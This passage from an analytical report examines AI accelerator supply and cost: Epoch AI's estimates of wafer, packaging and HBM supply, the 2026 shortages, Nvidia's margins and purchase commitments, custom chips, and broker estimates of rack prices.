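周 also reports a yield of more than 98% for the 5.5-reticle version, well above most of the 65–95% range that Epoch AI uses for the B200. At 98%, the hand-calculated cost of a B200 would fall from $6,310 to about $5,400. But the two yield figures may not measure the same thing, since a manufacturer can count only the faults in its own step and leave out packages that fail the customer's later tests.

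### How Epoch AI estimates supply

None of the suppliers publishes how much it can make, so Epoch AI uses a different method for each component.

Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers from TSMC's accounts, which break down wafer revenue by process. TSMC sold about $8.0 billion of 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is 400,000 wafers at an assumed price of $20,000 each. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, which brings the global total to about 445,000. It uses the same method for the 5-nanometre family, which includes Blackwell's process.

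Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer shipments in 2025 are between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter. Epoch AI suspects the difference comes from its assumption of a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. If TSMC charged more than that on average, the same revenue came from fewer wafers than Epoch AI estimated.

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity either. Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end figures, which rise from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 65,000–75,000 in 2025, and assumes steady growth in between.

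It measures the HBM market in dollars instead of units, dividing one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share. For example, $4 billion of sales and a 50% share would imply an $8 billion market. The shares come from the research firm Counterpoint and may be wrong in any one quarter. The annual totals are more reliable, because Micron has put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

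Epoch AI then estimates how much of this supply the four American designers used. It multiplies the number of each chip they made by the wafers, packaging and memory that each chip needs, including losses from manufacturing faults. Because a chip that Nvidia sells in April used its memory in February, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of each quarter's HBM and packaging to the previous quarter. It also adds chips that were still in stock or in production.

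| Component | Four designers' share, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | 46% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 5% | 7% |

Other analysts' figures mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The investment bank JP Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates 187,000. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%. The largest disagreement is over Google's CoWoS wafers in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 81,000 and JP Morgan at 96,000. JP Morgan's figure counts all the orders of Google's partner Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because many analysts rely on the same suppliers for information.

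### Why a 10% share can still leave room to grow

TSMC was selling the other 90% of the wafers to makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment, so the low figure for logic doesn't mean that it had spare capacity. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers together.

But an accelerator designer can outbid a phone maker. A $17,000 wafer yields enough good dies for about 19 B200s, which would sell for more than $500,000 even at the low end of Jensen Huang's price range. Nvidia could pay twice as much for the wafer with little effect on its profit. Epoch AI therefore says logic was a softer constraint than memory or packaging in 2024 and 2025.

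Outbidding other buyers is much less effective for HBM and CoWoS, because almost all the demand for them already comes from AI. One accelerator designer can take supply from another, but total supply grows only when the suppliers add capacity.

### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the tightest stage of production around the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year.

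The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers used 64–68% of the world's HBM during 2024, then 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Nvidia was moving to the memory-heavy B300, and American export controls had cut off most Chinese buyers.

The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. Estimated packaging demand in early 2025 is so close to estimated supply that in many runs of Epoch AI's simulation, chip designers use more packaging than existed. The 97% figure for HBM depends on guesses about Nvidia's inventory in January 2026. The overall shift is easier to trust because it fits what suppliers were saying at the time, when SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

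### Shortages in late 2026

By 2026 logic chips had become scarce too. On TSMC's April call, a JP Morgan analyst said that customers now seemed to see wafers as their biggest constraint. Wei expected supply to stay very tight and announced three new 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, although TSMC doesn't normally expand a process once it has reached its planned capacity. In October TSMC added a fourth factory, in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026).

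Packaging was also short again. In July, Wang (2026) reported that Wei had called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, Chen (2026) reported shortages of packaging and of both of TSMC's most advanced processes (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

Some of the causes lie outside the packaging step. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Longer tests mean that the same equipment can check fewer chips. Packaging tools also take longer to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports waits of up to eight months, compared with the usual three to six, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports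 at least seven to nine. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. That may still be true, since it orders equipment well in advance, but it has reportedly stopped haggling over prices so that the tools arrive on time.

Nobody outside TSMC knows how much packaging capacity the company will have. Tom's Hardware reports industry estimates of about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, citing the Taiwanese press, gives 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Capacity doubles in about one year by the first estimates and in two years by the second.

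Other companies are taking on some of the packaging work that TSMC can't handle. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but it won't expand production until 2028. Intel's rival packaging process, EMIB-T, could supply the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, according to TecnoAndroid, which is less than a tenth of TSMC's 2027 figure. For now, TSMC has to fly wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, so American customers still depend on Taiwan even for chips made in the United States.

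Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and ordinary memory is scarce too. Nvidia is reportedly putting less memory in its Vera Rubin racks because of high prices and short supply (TechNews, *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本*, 2026).

Epoch AI's dataset can't capture this last kind of shortage. It covers only the accelerator package, so it excludes the rack's ordinary memory and flash storage, and it includes substrates only as part of a fixed allowance per chip. A shortage of any of these parts could delay a rack full of finished accelerators without changing Epoch AI's three shares.

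### How fast supply responds to demand

TSMC's supply seems less fixed than Wei's timetable of three to five years for a new factory suggests. Its 3-nanometre process brought in 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, while the company's total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. These figures imply that 3-nanometre sales grew by roughly 70% in half a year, before any of the new 3-nanometre factories had opened.

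TSMC raises output without new buildings by converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines, shifting work between factories and getting more wafers out of each machine. These methods probably account for much of the increase, but they can't raise output indefinitely, and a converted line no longer makes the older product.

Some of the 70% may also reflect higher prices. Any estimate that divides revenue by a fixed price would count a 10% price rise as 10% more wafers, even if output hadn't changed. This problem could get worse in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering increases of 5–10% for advanced wafers, and that premiums for customers who want more than their allocation could push some costs up by as much as 25%.

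TSMC's allocations are private. Wei says that the company doesn't favour any customer. Chen reported in September, based on supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip-design arm recently gained a larger share of 3-nanometre production. Both could be true if the largest customers ordered earlier and committed more money. But an outsider can't tell from wafer counts whether a newcomer with the same money would get the same terms. This matters for the claim that cost is what concentrates frontier compute, because in a shortage a place in the queue may matter more than money.

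### China as a test of what money can buy

China has plenty of money for accelerators and a strong reason to make its own. Epoch AI doesn't track the output of the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, but the amount of memory they were able to buy gives a rough upper limit on how many accelerators they could have made.

American controls on HBM exports to China took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month, and Epoch AI calculates that they cost $1.3–1.7 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so the shipment could have supplied at most 1.75 million of those chips. The stacks were small and of an older generation. If each held 16 GB, as Epoch AI assumes, together they had as much memory as about 390,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

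The supply of foreign HBM to China then nearly stopped. Epoch AI estimates the value of HBM that the four American designers it tracks didn't use. This remainder includes Chinese purchases, but also purchases by other buyers, unsold stock and errors in the model. It fell from about $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $940 million in the first quarter of 2025. By the end of 2025 it was about $340 million, or around 3% of the market. Chinese companies could still draw on their stockpile, and the estimate doesn't count HBM made in China. But the companies could no longer replace the foreign HBM they used by paying more, because the three main suppliers had to follow the same rules.

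Chinese factories have no access to ASML's EUV machines, so they print the fine patterns on processor dies with older equipment, using several exposures for a layer that EUV can print in one. Each extra exposure takes time and makes faults more likely, because it has to line up with the others. By the simple yield formula used for the B200, tripling the density of defects would cut the yield of an 800 mm² die from 60% to 22%.

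Money can partly make up for a poor yield. A factory with a 22% yield needs nearly three times as many wafers for the same number of working dies, which is possible if a government is willing to pay for them and has enough older machines. Money can't make up for missing memory in the same way, because a processor die without HBM is of little use for training. Until Chinese companies can make HBM in volume, each accelerator they build with imported memory uses up part of a stock that they can't legally refill.

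A rich newcomer outside China faces no such ban. It could outbid other customers for wafers or help pay for a new memory line, as SK Hynix's customers have offered to do. But it would probably wait years for the extra capacity, and the companies already in the queue could make the same offer.

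## Company accounts: how price exceeds cost

Nvidia charges its customers about four times what its products cost, even though it has to compete for scarce wafers, memory and packaging. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8%, operating expenses of $9.2 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. Out of every $100 of sales, about $25 covered the direct cost of the goods, $8 covered operating expenses (mainly research, sales and administration), and $67 was operating profit, before interest and tax.

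### How much of the price pays for research

Research, which includes chip design, accounts for little of the price. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026) reports research spending of $7.5 billion for the quarter, or about $6.50 of every $100 of sales. Nvidia could have charged $33 for every $100 of goods it sold and still covered its direct costs and all its operating expenses.

Nvidia designed today's chips in earlier years, when it spent less on research, so one quarter may be the wrong period to look at. The table uses annual figures from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, an extract from the company's annual report. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 was mostly calendar 2025.

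| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research | Research per $100 of sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $8.7 billion | $14.20 | 72.7% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion | $9.90 | 75.0% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | $8.60 | 71.1% |

Nvidia spent $40 billion on research over the three years, about half its operating profit in the October 2026 quarter alone. Research spending fell from $14.20 to $6.50 per $100 of sales, but the gross margin ended two percentage points higher. If prices followed research costs, the margin should have shrunk as Nvidia spread those costs over more sales.

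Revenue from successful chips also has to cover failed designs, but Nvidia's research spending already includes the cost of its own failures. Some of the $67 is a reward to investors for taking a risk, though the accounts don't show how large a reward they would have needed.

### Why chip models imply 80% and the accounts show 75%

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make. At a price of $32,000, near the low end of the range Jensen Huang gave, that implies a margin of 80%, about five points above Nvidia's company-wide margin.

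Part of the difference comes from what Nvidia sells along with the chip. A board or rack contains parts that Nvidia buys from other companies, and it probably earns a lower margin on those than on its own GPUs. Even a small amount of these parts can lower the overall margin noticeably. If Nvidia sold each $32,000 GPU with $2,100 of bought-in parts resold at cost, the combined margin would be 75%. It would also be 75% if the parts cost Nvidia $3,200 and it sold them for twice that.

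Nvidia's total costs suggest that such parts are a large expense. Its direct costs in fiscal 2026 were $62.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $52 billion on accelerator components in 2025. Even if Nvidia had spent all of that, its other direct costs would have been about $10 billion, including a $4.5 billion charge for unsaleable H20 chips and orders.

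Nvidia also sells products for gaming PCs, workstations, cars and robots, but these explain little of the gap. S&P Global (2026) gives a gross margin of 58.46% for gaming in the July 2026 quarter. Edge Computing, the Nvidia group that includes gaming, made up 7.5% of revenue. If the whole group earned the gaming margin, the data-centre business earned about 76.3%, and the other products lowered the company's average margin by just over one percentage point.

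The cost model may also be based on the wrong chip. By 2026 Nvidia was mostly selling Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which have 288 GB of memory. Adjusting the hand calculation for the B200 to include that much memory raises the cost to about $8,100, for a 75% margin at the same $32,000 price. Large customers may also pay less than Huang's range. At $25,600, a $6,400 chip would have a 75% margin with no racks involved.

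Several factors could explain the five-point gap, and the accounts don't show how much each contributes. They do put an upper limit on a chip's cost if Nvidia's GPUs earn at least the data-centre average margin of 76.3%. A GPU that sells for $30,000 to $40,000 would then cost at most about $7,100 to $9,500 to make.

### What the H20 write-down adds

Epoch AI's check against the $1.9 billion H20 write-down, which gave the same 600,000 to 700,000 chips as separate reports, depends on excluding the rest of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20. According to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises one of Nvidia's filings, the full charge covered purchase obligations as well as excess stock. Purchase obligations are orders that Nvidia had placed with suppliers and could not simply cancel, so they don't correspond to finished chips. Epoch AI describes the $1.9 billion as an inventory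 write-down, and most of the other $2.6 billion was presumably for those orders. Dividing the full $4.5 billion by the same unit cost would give 1.4 to 1.7 million chips, more than twice as many as the separate reports gave.

Even the $1.9 billion may include some unfinished chips and uninstalled memory, which would mean fewer complete H20s. The agreement is still good evidence that the cost model is roughly right for a Hopper chip, because a model that was wrong by a factor of two would have missed the reported number by hundreds of thousands of chips.

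Write-downs also distort margins. Without the H20 charge, Nvidia's adjusted gross margin in the April 2025 quarter would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%. Reversing a write-down can later raise the margin. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X accelerators in 2025, then reversed $360 million when it got export licences and sold some of them. A single quarter's margin can therefore be a misleading guide to what the chips cost.

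### Why the margin is about to fall

In November 2025 Nvidia aimed to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s percent through the following year, according to Alpha Spread. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress lowered that target because memory prices had risen more than the company expected. She forecast 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, then 72–73% for fiscal 2028. The October quarter was better than she had predicted, but Nvidia kept its forecast for the January quarter.

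Nvidia had already agreed prices with many of its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the company is absorbing the higher costs to honour those orders. At a margin of 71.5%, direct costs are $28.50 of every $100 of sales, compared with $25.20 in October. If selling prices were fixed, the cost of each unit would have risen by 13%. On the $130 billion of sales that Nvidia forecasts for the January quarter, the lower margin would reduce profit by about $4.3 billion.

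Memory prices would have to rise by only one-third to have this effect, if memory still makes up about two-fifths of Nvidia's direct costs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, equal to about that share of its direct costs in fiscal 2026.

Kress said price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts around February 1, 2027. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how large they will be. If costs stayed at the January level, a price increase of 3.6% would raise the margin from 71.5% to 72.5%. But Nvidia expects memory to get more expensive. If its memory cost per unit doubled from the October level, it would need to charge about 27% more than in October to earn a 72.5% margin.

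Margin can fall without reducing profit per rack. Suppose a product costs $25 and sells for $100, and then both figures rise by $5. The profit is still $75, but the margin falls from 75% to 71.4%. In the January quarter, Nvidia will earn less on orders with fixed prices. After the repricing, the same margin could mean that customers are paying the full increase in memory costs.

### Supply commitments

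Nvidia has responded to the shortages by committing to buy parts and manufacturing capacity years ahead. Its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* put these commitments at $50.3 billion in October 2025, and its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put them at $95.2 billion three months later. They rose to $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mainly because of memory contracts.

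The table compares the July schedule in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* with the October schedule reported by Tom's Hardware.

| Due in | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
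| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Most of the new commitments are for fiscal 2028, and they roughly match everything Nvidia should need that year. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75%, to roughly $740 billion. At a margin of 72.5%, the direct cost of those sales would be about $204 billion. The match is partly coincidence, since some of the parts will go into products sold later, but Nvidia seems to have arranged about a year's worth of supplies before the year began.

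These contracts make it harder for a smaller rival to get supplies. A memory maker deciding whether to build a new production line wants a customer who will promise to buy the output for years. Nvidia can make that promise, and Kress indicated that it might also pay suppliers in advance or help them finance expansion. AMD's total revenue in 2025 was $34.6 billion, less than a tenth of Nvidia's commitments. Nvidia has also announced agreements with several substrate makers and packaging providers, so a rival can't assume that these smaller suppliers will have spare capacity.

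It is less clear that the contracts take chips away from anyone in the long run. They may pay for factories that wouldn't otherwise exist, and Google or Amazon could sign similar deals. Nvidia is also taking a large risk, because if demand fell it would still owe money for parts it no longer needed, as happened on a small scale with the H20. Losing a tenth of the $390 billion would cost it $39 billion.

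### Why buyers pay four times the cost

Scarcity is the simplest explanation for the gap between price and cost. When customers want more chips than are available, the price depends on what they will pay and can be far above cost. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth than Nvidia could supply, and that supply would limit sales at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

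Nvidia's past prices support this up to a point. They seem to depend on what else its customers could use. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) attributes most of the H100's price increase over its predecessor, the A100, to Nvidia taking a higher margin when it could. It attributes Blackwell's milder pricing to competition from AMD, custom chips and the many Hopper GPUs already in use.

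But AMD sells accelerators in the same shortage, and its results are much weaker. Its gross margin for 2025 was about 50%, though the comparison with Nvidia is rough because that figure includes chips for PCs and game consoles, and AMD doesn't publish a separate margin for accelerators. AMD's inventory is more informative. Its stock of finished products of all kinds doubled during the year, from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, although export controls and unsold chips of other types explain some of that increase. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's Instinct accelerators brought in only $7.2 billion in 2025 and notes that demand for one of them, the MI325X, was weaker than expected. Customers who couldn't get enough Nvidia GPUs don't seem to have bought every AMD accelerator they could find, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

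Performance per watt is a plausible reason to prefer Nvidia. A site's electricity supply limits how much hardware it can run. If a rival's chips do half as much work per watt, a buyer with one gigawatt gets half the output, even if the chips are free. Nvidia says it can sell about $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt with Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion with Blackwell. If output per watt also rises by 60%, the buyer gets as much computing per dollar of equipment as with Blackwell.

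Nvidia claims a far larger improvement, saying that Vera Rubin processes 30 times as much per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra. Its earlier claim that Blackwell was 30 times faster than Hopper gives some reason for caution. Patel and Nishball found that this figure came from a very favourable case. Nvidia had split the model across the older chips in the least efficient way and had run only the new system with 4-bit numbers, which take less work to process. They calculated that, at the same precision, the GB200 (Blackwell's combined CPU-and-GPU product) performed 47% more operations per watt than the H100. That is a useful gain, but AMD or Google could plausibly match it.

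Software gives customers another reason to stay with Nvidia. Engineers have built many programs and tools on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that switches to another chip has to rewrite and retest some of that software, and its expensive hardware may run below full speed in the meantime. Rich companies can manage this for their own models, as Google and Amazon have, but moving the customers who rent their machines is harder because each customer has its own code.

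Nvidia's networking helps it compete with AMD more than with Google. According to Patel and Nishball, Nvidia's NVL72 design lets 72 GPUs exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 50 gigabytes per second over the usual network between servers. Earlier Nvidia servers offered fast links among only eight GPUs. But Google had been linking 64 TPUs by copper cable since 2018, and a later TPU version connected 8,960 chips through optical switches.

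Although design costs are too small to explain Nvidia's price, they can keep competitors out. Nvidia's research budget of $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026 was more than twice AMD's estimated revenue from accelerators. A competitor doesn't have to match the whole budget, which also covers CPUs, network equipment and gaming chips. But it has to pay for a design before it sells anything, and a small producer spreads that cost over fewer chips.

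Scarcity probably explains why Nvidia can raise prices when its own costs go up. Nvidia's software and complete systems better explain why AMD can't charge as much in the same shortage. The public figures don't show exactly how much each factor contributes.

### Custom chips as a way round Nvidia's margin

Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own accelerators, but they still pay the partners that help develop and produce them. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make. At a 75% margin, Nvidia would sell it for $20,000. One of these partners would charge $10,000 at a 50% margin, or $12,500 at a 60% margin.

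The saving has to cover the cost of designing the chip and writing software for it. If that cost were $2 billion for one generation, a company that saved $10,000 per chip would need 200,000 chips to break even. At a million chips, design and software would add $2,000 to the cost of each. The dollar figures are hypothetical, but the volume is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon added 1.085 million Trainium2 chips in 2025.

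Broadcom's revenue gives a rough idea of what Google pays for its TPUs. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracts 40% for networking products and assumes that TPUs account for 85% of the rest, or about $5.5 billion. It then uses an assumed price to estimate that this revenue corresponds to 441,000 TPUs, so the resulting average of roughly $12,400 each mostly reflects that assumption. Its range of 261,000 to 628,000 TPUs implies an average between $8,700 and $21,000.

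Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, so outsiders can't tell how much Google saves. Amazon's costs are even harder to estimate. It designs Trainium through its subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, which don't disclose what they charge for each chip.

Nvidia announced in August 2026 that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Amazon would have little reason to keep buying from Nvidia if custom chips did everything Nvidia's GPUs do at half the price. Some of Amazon's cloud customers probably want Nvidia hardware because their software already runs on it. Amazon may also be unable to get enough of its own Trainium chips, since they need the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia's GPUs.

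Custom chips could still put pressure on Nvidia's prices, because Amazon and Google can threaten to buy fewer GPUs. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips. Kress, by then interim chief executive after Huang's departure, largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware. The margin forecast of 72–73% for fiscal 2028 suggests that Nvidia doesn't expect to cut prices much.

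A company that needs only 100,000 accelerators can't make the same threat. In the example above, designing its own chip would cost $20,000 per unit before manufacturing, as much as buying the finished chip from Nvidia. The largest buyers therefore have a way to get cheaper computing that most newcomers lack, even newcomers that can afford a cluster.

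## Price records and specifications: from chip to rack

An accelerator's price is only part of what a buyer pays, because Nvidia's customers mostly buy whole machines, such as servers with eight GPUs or racks with 72. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) put an eight-GPU B200 server at $600,000, or $75,000 per GPU, which is about twice what Jensen Huang said a Blackwell GPU costs on its own. The difference pays for the server's other parts and for the firms that assemble and sell it.

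The table compares four systems. The word in brackets shows where each figure comes from: a seller's quote, the maker's specifications or talks, a court exhibit, or an estimate by a broker or research firm. The price per GPU is the system price divided by the number of GPUs, and a dash means the figure is missing.

| | H100 server | B200 server | GB300 NVL72 rack | VR200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
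| Price | $281,000 (court) | $600,000 (quotation) | about $4 million (estimate) | $7.8 million or $9.1 million (estimates) |
| Price per GPU | $35,000 | $75,000 | $56,000 | $108,000 or $126,000 |
| GPUs | 8 (maker) | 8 (maker) | 72 (maker) | 72 (maker) |
| HBM | 640 GB (maker) | 1,536 GB (maker) | 20,736 GB (maker) | 20,736 GB (maker) |
| Rated power | 10.2 kW (maker) | over 8 kW for the GPUs alone (estimate) | 120 kW (maker) | 220 kW (estimate) |
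| Weight | – | – | 1.4 tonnes for the similar GB200 (maker) | close to two tons (maker) |
| Components | – | – | 600,000 (maker) | 1.3 million to nearly 2 million (maker, through the press) |

The H100 price comes from an indictment that lists 27 servers at $7.6 million.

The B200 server costs about a third more per GPU than the GB300 rack, although the rack has newer chips, more memory and faster links. The two prices probably apply to different buyers, so a small buyer may pay more per GPU for a weaker machine. Cao and colleagues give the list price of a single server. The $4 million price for the rack is Morgan Stanley's estimate of what a hyperscaler pays, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

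### Why estimates for one rack differ so much

Published prices for the Vera Rubin rack, the VR200 NVL72, more than doubled in four months. In February 2026 Moon (2026), in *Nvidia Vera Rubin First Look*, summarised a CNBC report that gave $3.5 million to $4 million, about 25% more than a Blackwell rack. In late March a source told Tom's Hardware that it would cost around $7 million. Morgan Stanley then estimated $7.8 million, and on 8 June Bernstein estimated $9.1 million. 卜 reports Bernstein's breakdown:

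| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs at $55,000 | $3.96 million |
| 36 Vera CPUs | $0.18 million |
| HBM4 | $1.09 million |
| Memory for the CPUs | $0.80 million |
| Storage | $1.28 million |
| Networking | $1.27 million |
| Cooling | $0.16 million |
| Power delivery | $0.15 million |
| Sum | $8.89 million |

The published parts add up to about $200,000 less than the $9.1 million total. A combined estimate for networking, cooling and power delivery is about $2 million, which is more than the sum of the three separate items. Using that estimate brings the rack to $9.3 million. The published parts are therefore consistent with the total to within about 2%.

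Morgan Stanley's and Bernstein's estimates differ almost entirely in memory and storage. Bernstein puts these at $3.2 million, while Morgan Stanley puts memory at about $2 million. The two brokers nearly agree on the other costs. Morgan Stanley uses the same $55,000 per GPU and $5,000 per CPU, which leaves about $1.7 million of its total for everything else. Bernstein says the lower estimate relied on outdated prices, especially for HBM. The HBM price increase it forecasts for 2027, when the racks ship in volume, adds about $750,000 to the cost of each rack.

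TrendForce's later and lower forecast for HBM4 would reduce Bernstein's total to between $8.5 million and $8.9 million, if nothing else changed.

Memory can't explain the February price of $3.5 million to $4 million, because Bernstein's rack would still cost $5.9 million if all its memory and storage were free. The February figure probably left out equipment that the brokers counted, or it was too low.

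Much of the added memory is outside the GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, the new rack has 54 TB of ordinary memory for its CPUs, compared with 17 TB in the GB200 rack, and at least $1 million of flash storage, compared with almost none. Morgan Stanley's estimate of the memory cost is 435% higher than for the GB300 rack, which implies about $370,000 for the GB300. On these figures, memory accounts for about $1.6 million of the $3.8 million increase between the GB300 rack and the new one. (The article's headline gives 485% instead of 435%, and $50,000 per GPU instead of $55,000.)

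A more expensive rack can still provide cheaper computing. Bernstein credits the VR200 with 3.5 times the computing power of a Blackwell rack. If the price rises from $4 million to $9.1 million, a dollar buys about 50% more computing power.

### Whether the $55,000 includes the HBM

The $55,000 price of a Rubin GPU probably excludes its HBM, even though the memory is inside the package and nobody can buy the GPU without it. Bernstein lists the HBM as a separate item, and Morgan Stanley probably does too. At the prices Tom's Hardware gives, the CPU memory and storage cost about $1.5 million, which leaves enough of Morgan Stanley's $2 million to cover the $340,000 of HBM that the rack would need at mid-2026 prices.

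If the $55,000 already includes the HBM, Bernstein has counted the memory twice and the rack costs about $8 million. If it doesn't, a complete GPU costs about $70,000.

Nvidia's margins offer a way to test whether the $55,000 GPU price includes memory. The hand calculation for a B200 with 288 GB of memory gave a cost of $8,700 at the mid-2026 HBM price, so a $55,000 GPU could include its memory and still earn a margin of 84%. At Bernstein's 2027 price of $53 per gigabyte, the cost would be $21,800 and the margin only 60%, far below the 72–73% that Nvidia forecasts for the whole company. To earn 72.5%, Nvidia would have to charge about $79,000. These numbers are rough because Rubin's dies and packaging differ from the B200's, but they suggest that $55,000 could include memory in mid-2026 but not in 2027 if Bernstein is right about memory prices. 卜 reports that Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass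 the increase on through flexible pricing. In that case, only the increase should be added to the $55,000, and the rack costs about $8.8 million.

Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt gives a looser check on the rack price. The company says it can sell about $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt with Vera Rubin, and it specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. These figures imply $100,000 per GPU, or $7.2 million per 72-GPU rack. Bernstein assumes that fewer racks fit into a gigawatt, which would raise the result to about $11 million. Both results include some equipment outside the rack, but the February price still looks hard to reconcile with either.

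### The Rubin Ultra forecast

BofA Global Research expects a Rubin Ultra rack with 144 GPUs to cost $21 million, or about $146,000 per GPU (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*). BofA estimates that an ordinary Rubin rack costs $6 million, or about $83,000 per GPU, and a Blackwell rack $3 million.

BofA's figures don't support Mujtaba's claim that HBM is the main cause of the increases. The HBM in a Rubin Ultra rack costs $1.5 million, about 7% of the total. From Blackwell to Rubin, the price of a rack rises by $3 million, of which HBM accounts for $226,000. However, BofA assumes that HBM costs only about $18.50 per gigabyte. At Bernstein's higher price for 2027, the HBM in a Rubin Ultra rack would cost $4.4 million.

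The $21 million is a forecast for a machine with no public price or final specification. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports that in 2025 Huang described a Rubin Ultra rack called NVL576, with 2.5 million parts and a power draw of 600 kilowatts. By March 2026 he was presenting a rack that links 144 GPUs.

### What the part counts include

Huang has cited part counts for Nvidia's racks since at least March 2024. Nvidia's *GTC Wrap-Up*, the company's account of its developer conference that month, lists the GB200 NVL72 at 600,000 parts and 3,000 pounds. A year later, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same part count for the Blackwell Ultra version.

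Component counts for Vera Rubin vary more. Wccftech's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems* gives a million. Particle News' *Nvidia details Vera Rubin AI rack with 10x performance per watt*, a news aggregator's summary, gives roughly 1.3 million, and Huang has said nearly 2 million. Nvidia apparently hasn't published a list that would explain the difference.

According to Moon, in CNBC's report, one board with two Rubin GPUs and a CPU has 17,000 components. The 36 boards in a rack therefore contain about 612,000 parts, just under half of the rack's 1.3 million. Four boards, with eight GPUs in total, would have 68,000. Tens of thousands of parts is therefore a reasonable figure for an eight-GPU system, and over a million for a rack.

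Most components on a circuit board are capacitors and resistors smaller than a grain of rice. The rack's other components include cold plates, hose couplings, connectors, power shelves, copper bars that distribute current, and the rails and chassis, according to SemiAnalysis. The unit that links the trays holds 5,000 copper cables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab*.

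Nvidia also lists 1,296 chips per Vera Rubin rack, including 12 in each GPU. It must be counting each memory stack as one chip.

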